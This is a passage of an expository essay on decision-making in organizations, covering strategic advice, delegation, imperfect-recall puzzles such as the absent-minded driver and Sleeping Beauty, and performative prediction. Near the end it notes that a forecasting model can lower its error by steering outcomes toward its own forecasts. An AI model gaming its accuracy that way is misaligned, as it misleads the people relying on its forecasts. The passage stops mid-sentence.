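| Her view and the yes man's report | 0.48 |
| Her view and the worker's best estimate | 0.36 |
| Her view and the worker's own signal, s | 0.33 |

Without the hint, the worker's best prediction of the manager's opinion would be 0.5s, which is also the best estimate of θ. Paying for agreement therefore works if the worker can learn nothing about the manager's errors, so a manager who pays this way should not reveal her opinion.

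The Overcoming Bias post objects that real managers with yes men make their opinions clear and let subordinates compare notes. It suggests that their own superiors judge them the same way, so a manager whose staff disagree with her looks incompetent and makes sure they know what to say. One reader wondered how common yes men are, since disagreeing with management had been more fashionable where that reader had worked.

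Prendergast's model also predicts that firms with this problem will centralise more decisions. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) considers supervisors who favour some workers over others. A firm could monitor its supervisors' judgements directly, but the risk of turning people into yes men can discourage it from doing so. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms may do better to make pay depend less on performance and to hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even when everyone can see that the rules give the wrong result in a particular case.

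### Asking a specialist or letting the specialist decide

Prendergast's worker cares about pay and effort, but a specialist may also care about the decision itself. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model of this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The specialist knows the facts, the manager doesn't, and both know how far apart their preferences are. The specialist can say anything without penalty, nobody can check it, and the manager can't commit in advance to how she will use it.

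For example, suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the specialist always wants $100,000 more than the right amount. Each person's loss is the square of the distance from the budget they want. The manager can't trust an exact figure, because if she did, the specialist would inflate it. But a vaguer report can be honest. If the specialist says only whether the right figure is below or above $300,000, the manager chooses the middle of that range, which is $150,000 or $650,000. When the right figure is exactly $300,000, the specialist wants $400,000, which is halfway between those two budgets, so he is indifferent between the reports. When the right figure is lower, he prefers the $150,000 budget, and when it is higher, he prefers $650,000, so he has no reason to misreport.

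A more detailed report would not be honest in this example, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the specialist's bias. Three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. The manager's average loss is about 0.031. If she lets the specialist decide, the budget is always 0.1 too high and her loss is 0.01.

Wouter Dessein made this comparison in 2002. For this kind of example, the average losses are:

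| Specialist's bias | Manager asks, then decides | Specialist decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein found that handing over the decision is better whenever the specialist could have told the manager anything useful, which here means the specialist's bias is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.29, the manager would learn nothing by asking, but a biased decision is still better than an uninformed one. Above that, she should keep the decision and choose the middle budget. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a trade-off between losing information and losing control.

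This assumes that the manager can commit to letting the specialist decide. Once the specialist announces a budget, the manager can subtract 0.1 to find the right one, and she will want to overrule the specialist. If the specialist expects this, the announcement is again only advice. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) observe that most real cases lie between keeping authority and giving it up entirely.

The result can also change if the specialist's advice passes through an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the message for selfish reasons, but this gives the junior official less reason to exaggerate. For some degrees of bias, this arrangement works better than delegation.

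Dessein's specialist also knows everything from the start, but in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only which action suits the expert. That knowledge is of little use to an expert who has to persuade someone else, because the listener discounts it, so the expert may instead study questions that matter to both. In those cases, asking the expert for advice is better than delegating the decision.

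Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that a manager who gives a worker control over one activity can make the worker more forthcoming about a second, if the two activities complement each other. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

Advice can go wrong even when both people rank the projects in the same way. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the manager can reject every project and spend the money elsewhere, an alternative the adviser doesn't care about. An adviser might recommend a steady project merely because the others are poor, but a risky one only when it looks excellent. A recommendation of the risky project is therefore more persuasive, even if risky projects are worse on average. This gives the adviser a reason to recommend it too often, sometimes when both would be better off with the steady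 one.

### Authority and the effort to learn

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) examines how authority affects what people bother to find out. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right to decide but knows nothing about the projects will approve whatever an informed worker suggests, so the worker has the real authority.

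In their model, neither the manager nor the worker knows at first which project is good, and each can spend effort to find out. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. The worker doesn't respond to bonuses, but prefers some projects to others. If the manager keeps formal authority, she overrules the worker whenever she is informed and disagrees.

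Suppose that the manager's favourite project earns the firm 100 and the worker's favourite earns it 80 on average. The worker values the manager's favourite at 0.2 and his own at 1, and a probability e of becoming informed costs him effort worth e²/2. The manager is informed 30% of the time, whatever she does. The worker's research then matters more to him if nobody can overrule him:

- If the manager keeps authority, the worker becomes informed with probability 0.7. The firm expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 80 = 69.2.
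- If the worker has authority, he becomes informed with probability 0.94. The firm expects 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 0.3 × 100 = 77.0.

The manager would do better to keep authority instead if she were informed 80% of the time, because keeping it would give 83.2 and delegating would give 80.0. She should also keep it if the worker valued her favourite project at 0.8. A worker with authority would then do less research, because if he found nothing, the manager might still suggest a project he liked almost as much as his own. He would become informed with probability 0.76 instead of 0.94, and delegating would give 68.0, less than the 69.2 from keeping authority.

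A manager may have to commit herself to not knowing too much. Aghion and Tirole argue that this is one benefit of giving her many subordinates. She has little time to check each of them, so they show more initiative, although she ends up approving some projects that she would have rejected. A subordinate has a similar reason to keep her uninformed. He will help her investigate only if her preferred project is worth more to him than his chance of getting his own way. In the original example, her project is worth 0.2 to him and his chance is 0.7, so he keeps quiet. If he had formal authority, he would gain by telling her what he knew, because she might find a good project when he failed to, and she couldn't overrule him.

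Aghion and Tirole think their predictions fit what firms do. Companies often leave manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions, and traditionally decide centrally on advertising, union negotiations and long-term investment, which affect the whole firm. Aghion and Tirole call for more thorough studies before treating this evidence as conclusive.

### When two divisions must fit together

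Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek show that a firm shouldn't necessarily centralise just because its divisions have to coordinate closely. In their model, each of two divisions has a manager who knows its local conditions. A division loses the square of the gap between its decision and its conditions, plus δ times the square of the gap between the two divisions' decisions, so δ measures the need for coordination. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between 1/2 and 1. Headquarters gives both profits equal weight but can't see local conditions. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, talk is free and nobody can check it, and the firm can commit only to who decides.

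Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they would tell each other, because headquarters is less biased. But as coordination becomes more important (a higher δ), headquarters gives less weight to local conditions, and managers exaggerate more because they expect it to impose a compromise. If managers make the decisions themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them more willing to listen to each other, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Communication with headquarters and communication between managers therefore become equally good as δ grows.

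Alonso and colleagues prove that if λ is above 1/2 and below 17/28, or about 0.61, letting the divisions decide is better however great the need for coordination. Centralisation wins only if both the bias and the need for coordination are large enough. Their formulas give these losses when the local conditions have a total variance of 1:

| λ | δ | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide | Fully informed headquarters |
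|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.454 | 0.478 | 0.400 |

The theorem ranks the structures, but the difference between them can be tiny. With λ at 0.6 and δ at 10, the advantage of letting the divisions decide is less than 0.0001. A firm that isn't sure how biased its managers are might reasonably centralise, since it would give up little if they turned out to be fair-minded. If it could set λ to exactly 1/2, the choice wouldn't matter, but managers usually need some stake in their own division to work hard for it.

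Their evidence comes from individual companies. At General Motors, Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas without giving up authority. In the 1980s and early 1990s, PepsiCo let Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC decide which projects to share. Other firms, including Procter & Gamble, centralised when they needed more coordination. These cases show that both structures exist. But firms choose their structure for reasons that also affect their profits, so comparing the firms raises the same problem as comparing rescued and unrescued projects.

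### Contracts based on a mistaken causal model

Everyone in these models understands how actions lead to results. In 2016 the economist Ran Spiegler proposed a way to model people who don't. These people have accurate records but interpret them using a causal diagram with missing or misplaced arrows. *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (Schumacher and Thysen, 2022) applies this idea to employment contracts.

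Their main example is a marketer who can make cold calls, which means phoning people who haven't asked to hear from the firm. Calls inform customers but damage the firm's reputation. The marketer thinks only about the information. Suppose the probability of high sales is 0.1, plus 0.5 if customers are well informed, plus 0.4 if the firm has a good reputation. A marketer who always makes calls has these beliefs:

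| Probability of | With calls | Without calls |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed customers | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Good reputation | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| High sales, in fact | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| High sales, as she believes | 0.66 | 0.36 |

She is right about what happens when she calls. But when she imagines not calling, she imagines the customers' information changing while the reputation stays at its present low level. She therefore thinks calls raise the chance of high sales by 0.30, when they raise it by 0.10.

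This makes her cheaper to motivate. Suppose calling costs her effort worth $300, she doesn't mind risk, she has no better job to go to, and the firm pays her only a bonus for high sales. If she understood the effect of calls, the bonus would have to be $300 / 0.10 = $3,000. With her mistaken beliefs, it need only be $300 / 0.30 = $1,000. On average she then earns $660, or $360 after the cost of her effort, which is less than the $560 she would earn without calling. The firm saves $1,320 in expected pay. If high sales are worth between $6,600 and $19,800 to the firm, it pays for calls only because she is mistaken.

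Experience may not correct her. If she always calls, her records contain no cases without calls. Even if she called half the time, she would overestimate the effect. Because calls both inform customers and create a bad reputation, her records would understate how much information helps sales, but she would still put the effect of calling too high, at 0.23. She could find the true figure by comparing sales with and without calls, but she sees no need to check because she believes that calls work only through information.

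Schumacher and Thysen prove that such a worker is still no worse off than if she had turned down the job, under one main condition. Whenever her diagram shows two things jointly causing a third, it must also have an arrow between those two, so that she allows for any correlation between them. She then correctly predicts her average earnings. The firm doesn't always gain from her mistakes. If calls *improved* its reputation, she would underestimate their effect and need a larger bonus.

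Some evidence suggests that experienced managers make mistakes of this kind. Schumacher and Thysen cite work by Bloom and colleagues (2013) on large textile factories in India, where managers did not believe that basic practices such as inventory control would raise productivity. They changed their minds only after consultants had helped them a lot and they had seen the practices work. Their initial disbelief fits a causal model with a missing link, though it doesn't show which link was missing.

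Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, show how an observer could work out a person's causal model from their choices. The choices reveal which causal chains the person has in mind and which confounders they adjust for. In one example, a drug company wants to know why a doctor seldom prescribes its treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The doctor has data on patients' health and on two brain changes associated with the disease, plaques and tangles, and may be mistaken about which correlations in the data are causal.

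Economists have developed this theory much further than they have tested it. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, call the economic evidence "still nascent". Psychologists have run many more experiments on causal reasoning, but have mostly studied how people learn true causes rather than what they do when they have the causes wrong.

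## When do an agent's separate choices depart from its best plan?

A person who forgets what they have already done is like a team whose members share the same interests but act at different times and can't talk to each other. John Isbell drew this comparison in 1957, as Piccione and Rubinstein recall in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The components of the decision procedure are then one agent's successive selves. Copies of a program are in the same position if no copy can tell which one it is.

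Such components can share an aim and know the same facts, yet still have an incentive to depart from the *ex ante optimum*, the best complete plan as judged before any of them has acted or learned anything. Whether they do depends on how each one forms beliefs about which component it is, and on whether it treats its own choice as evidence of what the others choose.

### The absent-minded driver

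Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither exit, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first, so he can't plan to act differently at each.

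Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so if the driver can't randomise, he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by always continuing. He wants to drop his plan, although his aims haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. And if he decides that he leaves at exits, this must be the first one, where leaving is worth 0, so he should continue after all.

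He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is:

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. But the conflict remains. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so it seems natural to put the chance that he is at the first at 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. By Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, a driver with this belief would prefer to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3.

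### What one choice controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. The driver chooses for both exits at once when he plans in the bar, but on the road he controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. The calculation that gives 1/3 treats a choice on the road as if it still determined what he does at both exits.

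Suppose he takes it as given that he will follow the plan at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are therefore worth:

- E[U | do(continue)] = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- E[U | do(leave)] = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If the driver plans to continue 2/3 of the time, continuing and leaving look equally good to him, so he has no reason to change the plan. If he planned to continue less often, continuing would look better, and if he planned to continue more often, leaving would look better. So 2/3 is the only stable plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had also found that the best plan is stable if the driver's selves act independently.

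The tie follows from how the plan's value changes with p. For any p, the causal advantage of continuing, multiplied by the average number of exits he reaches, is 4 − 6p, which is also the slope of 4p − 3p², or how fast the plan improves as p rises. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that the same relation holds for forgetful agents in general. No small change improves the best plan, so an agent who reasons this way has no reason to leave it.

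An evidential driver assumes instead that he will continue with the same probability at both exits, whatever probability he now picks. If α is his credence that he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is:

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

When α is 0.6, the best p is 1/3. But a driver who continues a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so α rises to 0.75 and the best p becomes 1/2. Each revision is half as large as the one before, and p settles at 4/9. His average payoff is then 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

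This driver leaves too often because he counts the second exit twice. He counts it once in his 40% credence that he is already there, and again when he imagines being at the first exit and making the same choice at the second. He can correct this by changing his beliefs. Every trip passes the first exit, so finding himself at an exit doesn't rule out any trip. If he gives each complete trip the same probability he gave it in the bar, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p² again, and he chooses 2/3.

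### Matching beliefs to choices

Philosophers dispute which of these beliefs is right, mostly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday, when she won't remember Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? *Thirders* answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up.

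Thirders have to accept that probabilities can change without new information, a claim Aumann, Hart and Perry defend in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). In their example, a car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit. At the start, the chance that it leaves at the second exit is 1/4. A passenger who finds himself at an exit and reasons as a thirder puts that chance at 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

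For someone who only has to act well, either answer can work. In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved that thirders who choose causally and halfers who choose evidentially are both immune to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to lose money. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why. Let P(w) be the probability of a possible world w before the experiment, n(w) the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and x(w) what she gains there from each bet she accepts. A policy of always accepting makes money on average if:

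the sum over all w of P(w) × n(w) × x(w) > 0

Causal thirders include n(w) in their beliefs, because they give more weight to worlds with more awakenings. Evidential halfers include it in their choices, because they assume that if they accept now, they accept every time. An evidential thirder does both and so counts n(w) twice, like the driver who settles at 4/9, while a causal halfer doesn't count it at all.

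In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described a set of bets that guarantees Sleeping Beauty a loss if she judges each one separately. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer considers every bet fair, so a tiny bonus would make her accept them all. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, losing 15 and winning 10. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, winning 15 and losing 10 each time she wakes. Either way she loses 5 overall. An evidential halfer takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way on every waking, so she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20 and refuses the waking bets.

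Matching beliefs to choices in this way doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal thirders in a more general version of the problem. Together with Hitchcock's bets, this would be an argument against causal theory itself. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal theory doesn't suit the problem. Others doubt that bets can show which beliefs are correct. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* warns that odd choices in betting games may have causes unrelated to beliefs, though it also shows that thirders maximise their average winnings in games where the payouts are added together.

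### Stable plans that aren't the best

The absent-minded driver is lucky to have only one stable plan. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with several. An agent can go left, right or straight on. If it goes left, it faces the same choice again and can't tell that it has already chosen. Later it must choose X or Y without knowing how it got there. It earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, and 1 for going right immediately and choosing Y. Every other route earns 0.

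The best plan is to toss a coin between left and right each time and then choose X, which earns 1/2 × 1/2 × 5 = 1.25 on average. But consider two other plans:

- *Always go right, then choose Y.* This earns 1. If the agent will choose Y, going right is best, and if it always goes right, Y is best. Neither a causal thirder nor an evidential halfer has a reason to change.
- *Always go straight on, then choose X.* This earns 0. A causal thirder still has no reason to change, because one unplanned turn never earns anything. An evidential halfer would switch to the coin toss, because that changes both turns together.

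Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proved that the ex ante optimum is always stable for evidential halfers, and that any plan stable for them is also stable for causal thirders, though some plans are stable only for causal thirders. Matching the two rules therefore never forces an agent off its best plan, but it may not lead the agent to that plan. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a stable plan can be worse than the best one by any amount. If an agent earns 1 for going left twice and a million for going right twice, going left twice is still stable. A firm's divisions can get stuck in person-by-person optimal plans in much the same way.

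### A sure loss between similar rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that every awakening looks the same to Beauty. Conitzer's Dutch book shows what can happen when awakenings look different but call for the same reasoning. Beauty now wakes on both days and, as before, forgets Monday by Tuesday. A coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin says "grey". In every white or black room, he offers one that costs 24 and pays 33 if it says "opposite". If she accepts them all, she loses 2 whatever happens:

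| | Coin says "grey" | Coin says "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should accept the early bet, because it gains 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the chance of "opposite" is now 2/3, because three equally likely situations fit what she sees and the coin landed "opposite" in two of them. A causal Beauty refuses the second bet, because it pays 22 on average and costs 24. An evidential Beauty assumes that she would also accept in a black room, because only the colour differs. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts and the bookmaker makes his profit.

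Her mistake resembles the selection bias in conditional markets. She counts the bet in the black room when it would win but not when it would lose, because seeing a white room has ruled out the only case in which it loses. Halfing can't correct this because it makes up for an evidential agent's extra counting only across moments that look exactly alike, while her choice is evidence about every moment at which she would reason the same way.

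She could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He also removes the memory loss by giving the two rooms to psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. Evidential twins accept the same bets and lose the same 2. He is more hesitant to call two people irrational for this, but the twins, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, want exactly the same thing. Two copies of a program that receive slightly different inputs would be in the same position.

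### Copies, restarts and simulations

Both papers by Tewolde and colleagues list reasons why an AI agent might act without good memory, even though software can have it. Privacy rules may require the agent to delete what it has learned. It may run on many machines that can't communicate with each other, or users may start many copies of it. Its developers may test it in simulations that it won't remember when it acts for real. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker were designed to forget unimportant details of earlier play to save computation.

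One of their examples is a driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a serious error, but may not store information about that person. Each time it starts, it has to judge from scratch how good the driver is. Suppose that half of all drivers are poor and make four serious errors a year, and the other half are good and make one. At each error the assistant can stop the car. This gains 1 if the driver is poor and costs either 2 or 6 if the driver is good. Always stopping gains 1 per driver per year on average if the cost is 2, and loses 1 if the cost is 6. The assistant's own estimate depends on its two rules:

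| Credence that the driver is poor | Way of choosing | Cost of 2 | Cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (thirder) | Causal | +0.4, stops | −0.4, doesn't stop |
| 0.5 (halfer) | Evidential | +1.0, stops | −1.0, doesn't stop |
| 0.8 (thirder) | Evidential | +2.8, stops | +2.0, stops |
| 0.5 (halfer) | Causal | −0.5, doesn't stop | −2.5, doesn't stop |

The two matched pairs choose correctly in both cases, and each mismatched pair gets one case wrong. The mismatch here is within one agent, rather than between an agent and its overseer.

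Copies may also need to randomise. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones and is meant to learn what people like. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, they all show the same content and the system learns very little.

Labelling the decision-makers can help even more than randomising. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one can and should describe such problems so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one trip. For instance, two copies of the driver, A and B, could each handle one exit, in a random order that neither knows. If A always continues and B always leaves, they earn 4 when A comes first and 0 when B does, or 2 on average. Without labels, the best average they can achieve is 4/3. But if both copies start by continuing with probability 2/3, neither gains by changing alone, so somebody has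 to assign the roles.

A causal agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it could be a simulated copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an agent who thinks it equally likely that it is the real chooser or a simulation that the predictor is running. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if the agent is real. Causal theory therefore recommends taking one box, which is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

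Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and other agents that aren't exact copies. If the other party's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent changes its probabilities, they can always find beliefs about being simulated that make the ex ante optimum stable for a causal agent. If the behaviour jumps at some probability, in some cases no reasonable rule for such beliefs makes the optimum stable. Cooper and colleagues also don't rule out other stable plans.

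A designer might prefer to calculate the best plan and install it in every copy, but finding that plan is NP-hard, as it is for teams. Stable plans for causal thirders are easier to find, because a program can keep adjusting a plan in small steps until it stops improving. But this search may stop at a poor plan, such as going left twice.

Tewolde and colleagues (2024) argue that AI agents and teams should judge each choice by its effect on the average result of the whole plan, even though an agent controls only the choice in front of it. Suppose a plan reaches a decision once in 1,000 runs, and a mistake there lowers that run's result by 1. For the copy of the agent facing that decision, the loss is 1, but the plan's average falls by only 0.001. Avoiding the mistake is better by either measure, but the two measures justify different amounts of effort. Tewolde and colleagues think the copy's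 measure may suit humans, who care about their current selves.

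## What goes wrong when advice comes from a model trained on past decisions?

A firm with complete records doesn't have the forgetful driver's problem, but its own decisions determine what goes into those records. In the rescue example, past projects succeeded 50% of the time with a rescue and 70% of the time without one, even though rescues help. Suppose the firm follows its adviser and stops rescuing projects. Half of the next 100 projects are troubled, as before, and 55 succeed instead of the 70 the adviser forecast.

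The adviser adds these results to the records. The success rate without a rescue falls to 90 out of 150, or 0.60, and it will approach 0.55 as more results come in. But the rate for rescues stays at 0.50 because the firm no longer tries any, so the adviser keeps recommending against them. Its forecast for unrescued projects becomes more accurate, but the firm cannot learn from the new records that rescuing every project would raise the success rate to 0.65.

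Retraining can correct a smaller bias. If managers had rescued 65% of troubled projects and 35% of healthy ones, the forecasts would have been 0.575 with a rescue and 0.625 without. The firm would still have stopped rescuing projects, but the disappointing results would eventually have lowered the no-rescue forecast below 0.575, and the adviser would have changed its recommendation. With these success rates, the error becomes permanent only if managers rescued more than 70% of troubled projects.

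A few exceptions to the new policy may not help unless they are random. If managers break the policy only to rescue troubled projects, 40% of those rescues succeed, which makes rescuing look even worse.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

The firm's adviser made a separate forecast for each option. Many medical models make only one forecast per patient, and it holds only if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the past.

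In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would remove the care that had lowered their risk.

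The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers considered them too risky to use. They knew how to correct the error about asthma but worried more about similar errors they couldn't see, such as a learned link between pregnancy and lower risk. They chose a simpler model that gave each factor a visible weight. Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a newer kind of model that graphs each factor's influence. Asthma again seemed protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Someone who notices such a graph can delete or redraw it, but redrawing it correctly requires medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

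Retraining might not fix such an error either. Suppose pneumonia kills 5% of asthmatic patients in intensive care and 25% of those at home, and a hospital admits any group with a forecast risk above 10%. The original model forecasts 5%, so the hospital sends asthmatic patients home and 25% of them die. A model retrained on those deaths forecasts 25%, so the hospital admits the next group and 5% die. The next model forecasts 5%, and the hospital sends patients home again. Each forecast is wrong for the group it affects because it matches the death rate of the previous group, which received the opposite treatment.

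The harm can also be hard to detect, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show. In their example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and keeps the treatment for patients with the best forecasts. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most. With some illustrative numbers, and equally many patients of each kind, the survival rates might be:

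| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All patients | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

*Discrimination*, the usual measure of a model's quality, is the probability that the model gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its discrimination stays the same or improves once doctors use it, and *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. This model is both, because its discrimination improves and survival falls by ten percentage points.

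They work out when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients doesn't change. If doctors give a helpful treatment to the patients with the best forecasts, the model is always self-fulfilling. Using it does harm if doctors used to treat everyone, because some patients lose the treatment, but does good if they used to treat no one. Discrimination improves in both cases. If doctors instead start giving an effective preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, discrimination gets worse, because those patients now do nearly as well as the others. A hospital would be wrong to drop the model for this reason.

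Another common test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a forecast of 0.40 survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which was calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, the treatment either stays the same or makes no difference. A model that passes the test both before and after has therefore not changed any group's outcomes. The radiotherapy model fails, because only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.40 now survive. This failure would alert the centre to a change, but a model that had saved lives would fail too. Retraining would then remove the warning, because the new model would correctly forecast 0.20 for patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre would go on withholding the treatment that could have raised their chance of survival to 0.40.

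Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors get access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes. They also advise developers to forecast what would happen under each treatment. They point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focuses mainly on predictive accuracy.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call forecasts *performative* when they influence the outcome they are about. They distinguish two goals for the forecaster:

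- A *stable* forecast is the most accurate one for the results it produces, so retraining on those results gives the same forecast again.
- An *optimal* forecast has the lowest error of all, when the error of each forecast is measured on the results that it would itself produce.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, but the same mathematics applies to loans. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a risk of 50%, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The bank sees 70% of them default and changes its forecast to 70%. The rate rises to 74%, so the bank forecasts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. The forecast settles at 75%, where it matches the default rate.

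The stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% would have a lower error, 0.183, even though only 77% of the borrowers would then default. It exaggerates the risk, but it also pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the results easier to predict. A forecaster who wants to be accurate can therefore gain by steering the outcome, as the experts in earlier examples could. Zero-sum training of forecasters is one way to discourage this. Neither forecast is enough for the bank to set an interest rate, because it needs to know how the borrowers would do at each rate.

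*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable forecast can even have the *highest* possible error. Suppose a coin responds more strongly to the forecast. It lands heads half the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 100% comes true 90% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.10. But retraining lowers the forecast to 90%, which produces heads 82% of the time, then to 82%, and so on toward 50%. A 50% forecast matches the odds, but its average squared error is 0.25, the worst of any forecast.

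Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable forecast if the results change gradually enough with the forecast and the measure of error has a suitable shape. The asthma example breaks the first condition, because a tiny change in a forecast near 10% can send a patient home. Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal forecasts are close together if the forecast's influence is weak enough. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers often aim for stability because it is easier to find and verify, even though users usually want the optimal forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists an open problem, which is to identify the natural settings where stable and optimal forecasts coincide.

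The firm's adviser has also reached a stable point. It forecasts 0.50 with a rescue and 0.55 without, so the firm rescues nothing, and the firm's new records provide no evidence for changing either forecast.

### When a predictor takes the expert's place

So far, a person has acted on the model's forecast. A model can also act directly, by predicting what an expert would do and doing it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a mistake that such a model can make even if its predictions of the expert are perfect:

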